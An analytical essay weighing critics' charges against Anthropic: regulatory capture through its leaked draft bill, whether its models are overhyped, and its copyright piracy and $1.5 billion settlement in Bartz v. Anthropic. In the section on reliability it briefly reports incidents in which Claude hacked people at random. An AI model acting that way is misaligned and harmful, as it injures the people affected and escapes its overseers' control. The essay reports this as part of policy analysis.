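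"Capture" has two meanings in this dispute. Alexander describes the more popular one, in which politicians decide that AI is too dangerous for anyone except a few well-connected companies and ban their smaller rivals. Gebru uses the word to mean that companies avoid outside control by policing themselves. The White House accord fits her description well because the companies agreed to standards that no law requires them to meet.

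Anthropic's public proposals fit neither meaning very well. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei records the company's support for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which he describes as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He also asks for binding federal regulation modelled on that of aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed. Most small companies would fall below the threshold, and developers would not be policing themselves, because the outside tests would be compulsory.

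Anthropic also urged Congress that month not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

The evidence for capture became stronger on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out when the government could have blocked a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. It also had to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court.

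Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). Under Anthropic's draft, however, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The effect on states would have been uneven.

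| Area of state law | Effect of Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports for frontier models | Federal law replaces state law, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |
| Suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | State legislatures and courts lose the power |
| Child safety and civil rights | States keep their laws |
| Whistleblowers and common-law liability | States keep their laws, according to Anthropic |

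Common-law liability lets an injured person sue for damages under principles that judges have developed. The last row comes from a reply to the critics by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, which appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If he is right, people harmed by AI could still have sued, so the draft doesn't support Gebru's point about liability. It does support a related point about existing law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

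So the draft would have loosened control over the catastrophes Anthropic warns about, while leaving states free to protect children and civil rights. If the company talked about catastrophe to get rid of laws on present harms, its bill should have done roughly the opposite. The draft also complicates Müller and Spielkamp's claim that longtermists conveniently choose risks that don't threaten company profits, because blocking a new model is one of the most expensive things a government could do to Anthropic. Hashim thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it, and that it put its business interests ahead of safety.

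The warnings probably helped Anthropic gain this influence. Cimino says federal policymakers wanted to see what the company's safety proposals would look like as a bill, so the company wrote one. Politicians who take a danger seriously will turn to the people who seem to understand it best, and in AI those people often work for the companies that need regulating. This is the most convincing form of the capture claim, and it holds even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

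Anthropic's leaders have since retreated. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. He also listed steps that had lost it money or political goodwill, and said it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial but thinks the company had to take several of these steps for other reasons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei wrote in December that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and admitted that the draft's override of state law was too broad.

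It is also doubtful that Anthropic has captured much. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company. A draft leaked, angered the company's natural allies and went back for rewriting, which is evidence of attempted capture but not of success.

Bender's narrower complaint, that the agenda is built around the wrong harms, is more convincing. Amodei's June essay does discuss job losses and suggests wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. He also says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices their data centres cause. But he calls public hostility to the centres "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxieties. Bender wants lawmakers to hear about the centres from people who live near them, some of whom may object to the data centre itself.

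### Unreliable or powerful

Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" and Bender's "unsubstantiated claims of power" both rest on the premise that the products are much worse than the companies say, which the evidence supports only in part. If the premise is true, warnings of superintelligence are absurd and regulators should deal with the faults.

The evidence against it comes from programming. As Amodei noted in June, AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, although four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line. He also wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had revealed serious risks to cybersecurity. Anthropic delayed Mythos, which Mowshowitz accepts was costly, and it would be odd to make that sacrifice over a product that didn't work. Bender's point that fluent text isn't evidence of understanding matters little for code, because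 people can see whether a program works.

Gebru is right that there are faults too. AlgorithmWatch studied language models around elections in Germany and Switzerland, and Müller and Spielkamp report that the safeguards against misinformation were poor at recognising and protecting regional candidates. Whisper's invented sentences are another such fault.

Both kinds of evidence can be right. A model can be very useful to a programmer even if many of its attempts are bad, because the programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. A voter who asks a chatbot about a local candidate cannot test the answer as quickly. Models can therefore be extraordinary at some work and unreliable at other work that looks easier, and a company oversells its product if it advertises success at the former as a guide to how the model will do at the latter.

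Seymour doubts the warnings for a different reason. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, so stories about machines that plot against people mistake a regularity in its behaviour for a cause. But a system can do damage without having goals. One of Calvin's complaints, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people at random, and blamed a "misconfiguration" instead of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back. Such incidents involve both a faulty product harming people now, which is Gebru's concern, and an early loss of control, which is the safety researchers' concern, so a regulator who investigated them properly would be doing what both groups want.

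If the systems are powerful, the advertising claim has to change, because the companies would no longer be making up their products' abilities, although true warnings can also attract investors. The attention claim becomes harder to sustain, because capable models worsen several present harms and so give people more reason to discuss them. The capture claim becomes more serious, because a company has more to gain from writing the rules for a powerful technology than for a disappointing one.

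Many of the harms on Bender's list don't depend on how good the models are. A data centre uses the same electricity whether its chips are producing working code or invented facts. The same is true of her remark about bosses, because an employee whose manager replaces them with Claude is out of work even if the manager is wrong to believe that Claude can do the job.

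## How commentators used the Bartz v. Anthropic case

The writers who brought Bartz v. Anthropic also complain of a harm that doesn't depend on how good the models are. Anthropic copied millions of books from pirate websites without paying for them. Because they sued, a judge has described in detail who did the copying and what they wrote to each other about it, which is better evidence than most arguments about the company's character have.

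### The downloads

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco. They accused the company of "large-scale theft" and of "strip-mining" human expression, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Their complaint also contrasted the copying with Anthropic's claim to work for the public benefit.

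Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his June 2025 *Order on Fair Use*. In January or February 2021, within weeks of Anthropic's founding, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated books. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Mann knew the first two collections were pirated and that Anthropic knew the third was too.

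A second ruling, the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), quotes staff messages. When the co-founder saw that PiLiMi was ready to download, he wrote "just in time!" to his colleagues. One answered "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site that PiLiMi had copied. The acquisition was planned, and several people knew about it. Engineers had already compared PiLiMi with their LibGen files so that they would download only the books they lacked.

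Alsup wrote that Anthropic had many places to buy books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Dario Amodei called "legal/practice/business slog". But Alsup gave no date for Amodei's phrase and didn't write that Amodei ordered or approved Mann's downloads. Amodei knew about LibGen by the time the company switched to buying books in 2024, because he and the head of training discussed the cost of buying everything in it.

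By then Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic made this change six months before the authors sued, possibly because it feared a lawsuit.

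No jury tested this account. Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, so Alsup had to accept the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies. For that motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith but argued that this was irrelevant to fair use. Alsup didn't base his decision on bad faith, but he noted that it would matter later in deciding whether any infringement was wilful.

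### The ruling

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. Judge Alsup applied these factors separately to three things Anthropic had done.

Alsup held that training language models on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". He compared it to a person reading the modern classics, remembering them and then writing something new. The authors argued that the models had memorised their books, and Alsup assumed they had, but the authors didn't allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy. He also assumed that Claude would produce a great many competing books, but thought this no more violated copyright than teaching schoolchildren to write well.

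Scanning the purchased books was fair use for the narrower reason that Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and replaced it with a digital file, and there was no evidence that the files had left the company.

Alsup ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use and found that all four factors counted against it. Anthropic had planned to keep the books "forever", including those it had decided never to use for training. Buying a copy later would not absolve the company of stealing one earlier, though it might reduce the damages. Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated library.

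How much the pirated books contributed to Claude is less clear. Alsup recorded that Anthropic had trained models on parts of all three collections. In the settlement, however, the company stated that no model it had released commercially was trained on LibGen or PiLiMi. That statement doesn't cover Books3. Both accounts can be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were internal, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) reports the company's claim that it stopped a run in 2022 to remove the books. The pirated books were also useful for research, since Alsup noted that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped using them, and the company then looked for books of similar quality to buy.

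### The settlement

On 17 July 2025 Alsup allowed the three authors to represent everyone who owned the right to copy a qualifying book from LibGen or PiLiMi. The class covered nearly half a million works. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that Anthropic now faced theoretical damages of more than $70 billion, since the law allows up to $150,000 for each work. The two sides disclosed a settlement on 26 August and its terms on 5 September. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, and destroy the pirated files.

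Alsup at first refused to approve the deal. He criticised it and set another hearing for 25 September, according to Straight Arrow News' *An AI bot used their words. Now, authors are demanding compensation*. He gave preliminary approval at that hearing. He also worried that what he called "add-on" law firms would try to claim part of the fund, and said only the lawyers he had appointed could be paid from it.

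Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she overruled every objection, including complaints that the sum was too low. Owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the 482,460 works, an unusually high rate for a class action. The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then for $187.5 million, which she thought would be a windfall. She valued their time at about $27.1 million and awarded them 3.75 times that, or $101.6 million, just under 7 percent of the fund.

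Three appeals followed in August. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, reports that law firms denied a share of the fees filed the first two. A class member filed the third, objecting to the payouts, the fees and the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights. The court told her to refile it in the proper form, and in early September it was still unclear whether her appeal would delay payments to authors.

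Copyright owners made 350 valid requests, covering 1,802 works, to leave the settlement and keep their right to sue. About a hundred of the authors and publishers who left have since sued Anthropic. The settlement leaves everyone free to sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

### The size of the penalty

Whether $1.5 billion is a severe penalty depends on what it is compared with. The first two rows of the table multiply the legal amount per work by the 482,460 works on the list.

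| Comparison | Total | The settlement as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legal minimum, $750 a work | $362 million | 415% |
| Maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 a work | $72.4 billion | 2% |
| Revenue Anthropic expected over the next 12 months (September 2025) | At least $5 billion | Up to 30% |
| Anthropic's valuation in September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's valuation at its listing in November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

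Anyone who thinks the penalty hurt Anthropic can cite the company's revenue. Fortune (2025) also calculated that the settlement came to more than a tenth of the money Anthropic had just raised from investors. The company faced a greater danger before it settled. The Decoder's *Anthropic settles with authors who sued* reports that Anthropic described itself as under existential pressure, and Writer Beware (2025) called the class action a "potential extinction-level event" for the company.

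Someone who thinks Anthropic got off lightly can cite its valuations or the legal maximum. Revenue is a better guide to how hard it was to find the cash in 2025, although Anthropic can pay in instalments until September 2027. The valuations, which reflect the company's prospects better than revenue does, show that the penalty did them no lasting damage.

These figures don't show whether piracy was cheaper than obeying the law. At the September hearing, Alsup said that Anthropic could have bought printed copies for as little as $1 each, and that "$3,000 is way more than that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. Copyright owners received nothing for most of the pirated copies, which were duplicates or did not meet the class's conditions. But even if the $1.5 billion is spread over all seven million copies, Anthropic paid about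 $214 for each, far more than the price of a second-hand paperback. Piracy was therefore a worse deal than buying printed books, as the company did three years later, unless having the books early was worth a great deal to it.

### Hypocrisy

The three authors who sued made the most obvious charge, that a company claiming to serve the public took books it could have bought. The evidence is strong. Judge Alsup listed the alternatives Anthropic had, and Anthropic's later purchases confirm that it could have bought the books, including the plaintiffs'.

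The timing makes the charge worse, because Mann downloaded Books3 when Anthropic was at most two months old, before it had a product to sell or had announced any outside investment. Anthropic's critics within the safety movement tend to describe a principled company that gave in to commercial pressure as it grew, but on this subject, at least, it had no early period of good behaviour.

Anthropic's conduct in court has drawn less attention but may be more relevant to whether people should trust it. Alsup wrote that the company had "dodged discovery" about what else its engineers did with the library. It had also handed over a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then demanded it back. Defendants often guard their records, but Anthropic publicly supports laws that would make AI developers disclose more about how they work.

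The case shows that in 2021 and 2022 Anthropic was willing to ignore other people's legal rights when respecting them would have been slow and expensive, which is a good reason not to rely on its voluntary promises. It doesn't show that the company's leaders are insincere about catastrophe, since a person can fear a dangerous technology and still treat copyright as a nuisance.

In *Burning the Past to Build the Future*, Gonzales (2026) criticises Project Panama, Anthropic's programme of buying and scanning printed books, for consuming old human writing while AI makes new human writing harder to find. The court allowed this practice, and the objection would apply even if Anthropic had never pirated anything.

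### A cost of doing business

Others concluded that Anthropic had settled the case cheaply. An objector to the settlement, whom the court's order identifies only as Johnson, made this argument most clearly. According to AI Law Wiki, Johnson objected that the deal lets AI companies settle mass piracy for less than the price of licences. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, didn't go that far, but in *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors in landmark AI settlement* he called it "wild" that such a payment could feel like a win for the company.

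Johnson's comparison with licences has a legal problem, because Alsup ruled that Anthropic had to obtain the books lawfully but didn't need a licence to train on them. Anthropic could therefore have complied by buying the books, which would have been much cheaper than the settlement. Johnson's objection is stronger if Alsup was wrong about training. The Authors Guild thinks he was, partly because he treated a market for training licences as something that might develop when it already existed.

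There is also no sign that Mann or anyone else expected a bill like this and decided it was worth paying. The worry is more serious for the next company, because Fortune's experts thought the settlement would become a benchmark for other AI companies that want to settle, and a company that knows the likely price can budget for it. That would still be a large risk, since the next group of authors could refuse to accept 2 percent of the maximum.

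### Accountability

Mary Rasenberger, the head of the Authors Guild, welcomed the settlement in JURIST's *Anthropic agrees to $1.5B settlement in AI piracy lawsuit* (2025), saying it showed the AI industry that pirating authors' work has "serious consequences". Graeber was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had faced "a Goliath like Anthropic", but he told NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that he had turned down so much work during the case that the settlement left him poorer.

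Many authors were less pleased with how the money was divided. After fees and expenses, the payment for each claimed work should be about $3,127. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the publisher normally takes half, leaving the author with about $1,560. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million. One writer complained that her first publisher had cost her the payments for three books by failing to register them, and would now collect half the money for the two it had registered. Cohen, who is also in line for a payment, asked whether money could ever fully compensate authors.

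Rasenberger is right that the case imposed a real cost, and it did so through ordinary copyright law. This counts against Gebru's warning that AI companies are escaping liability under existing laws. Anthropic tried to defend its pirated library as fair use and failed. But copyright owners have an unusual advantage, because the law sets a minimum payment for each registered work without requiring them to prove what they lost. Someone who gets wrong information about a medicine from a chatbot, or loses a job to one, has no comparable advantage. Neither do authors whose publishers never registered their books.

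### The ethics scholars and effective altruism

Gebru, Bender and Torres don't appear to have drawn any of these conclusions in public. The case would fit Gebru's argument that regulators should control the data AI companies take, and it involves a present harm of the kind that she and Bender say "safety" talk obscures. But the people who used it against Anthropic were mostly authors, their representatives and technology writers.

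Nobody seems to have blamed the piracy on effective altruism either. The messages Alsup quoted in his fair use ruling are about trouble and expense, and he wrote that the only justification offered for the pirated library was "Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience". The messages don't support the argument a critic might make, that the founders thought copyright mattered little compared with having careful people build AGI first.

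Meta's conduct also counts against an explanation based on effective altruism. Meta has no comparable ties to the movement, yet Fortune reports that internal emails suggest it knowingly used LibGen too. Competition for good training data is enough to explain both companies' behaviour.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no jury found it liable. That matters legally, but it is a poor answer to the charge of hypocrisy, which depends on what the company did. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads in its reply to a lawsuit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who had opted out of the settlement.

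Authors have also brought similar cases against Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't help much against people who object to the company's claim to be unusually good, since they are complaining that it behaved like those rivals.

Anthropic's best reply is that it won on training, the question that mattered most to its business. Aparna Sridhar, its deputy general counsel, told NPR that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". That overstates the ruling, which came from one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. The settlement also kept it from being tested on appeal. Meta won a similar case in 2025, but only because the authors who sued hadn't shown that its use of their books harmed the market for them, so better evidence could produce a different result. Bartz, who thinks the harm is obvious,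 told NPR that AI companies are using the technology "to essentially try to put us out of a job".

A favourable ruling on training also doesn't excuse the pirated library. Anthropic still disputes this, and in the Gilbert case it has asked the court to declare that its copying of his book was fair use.
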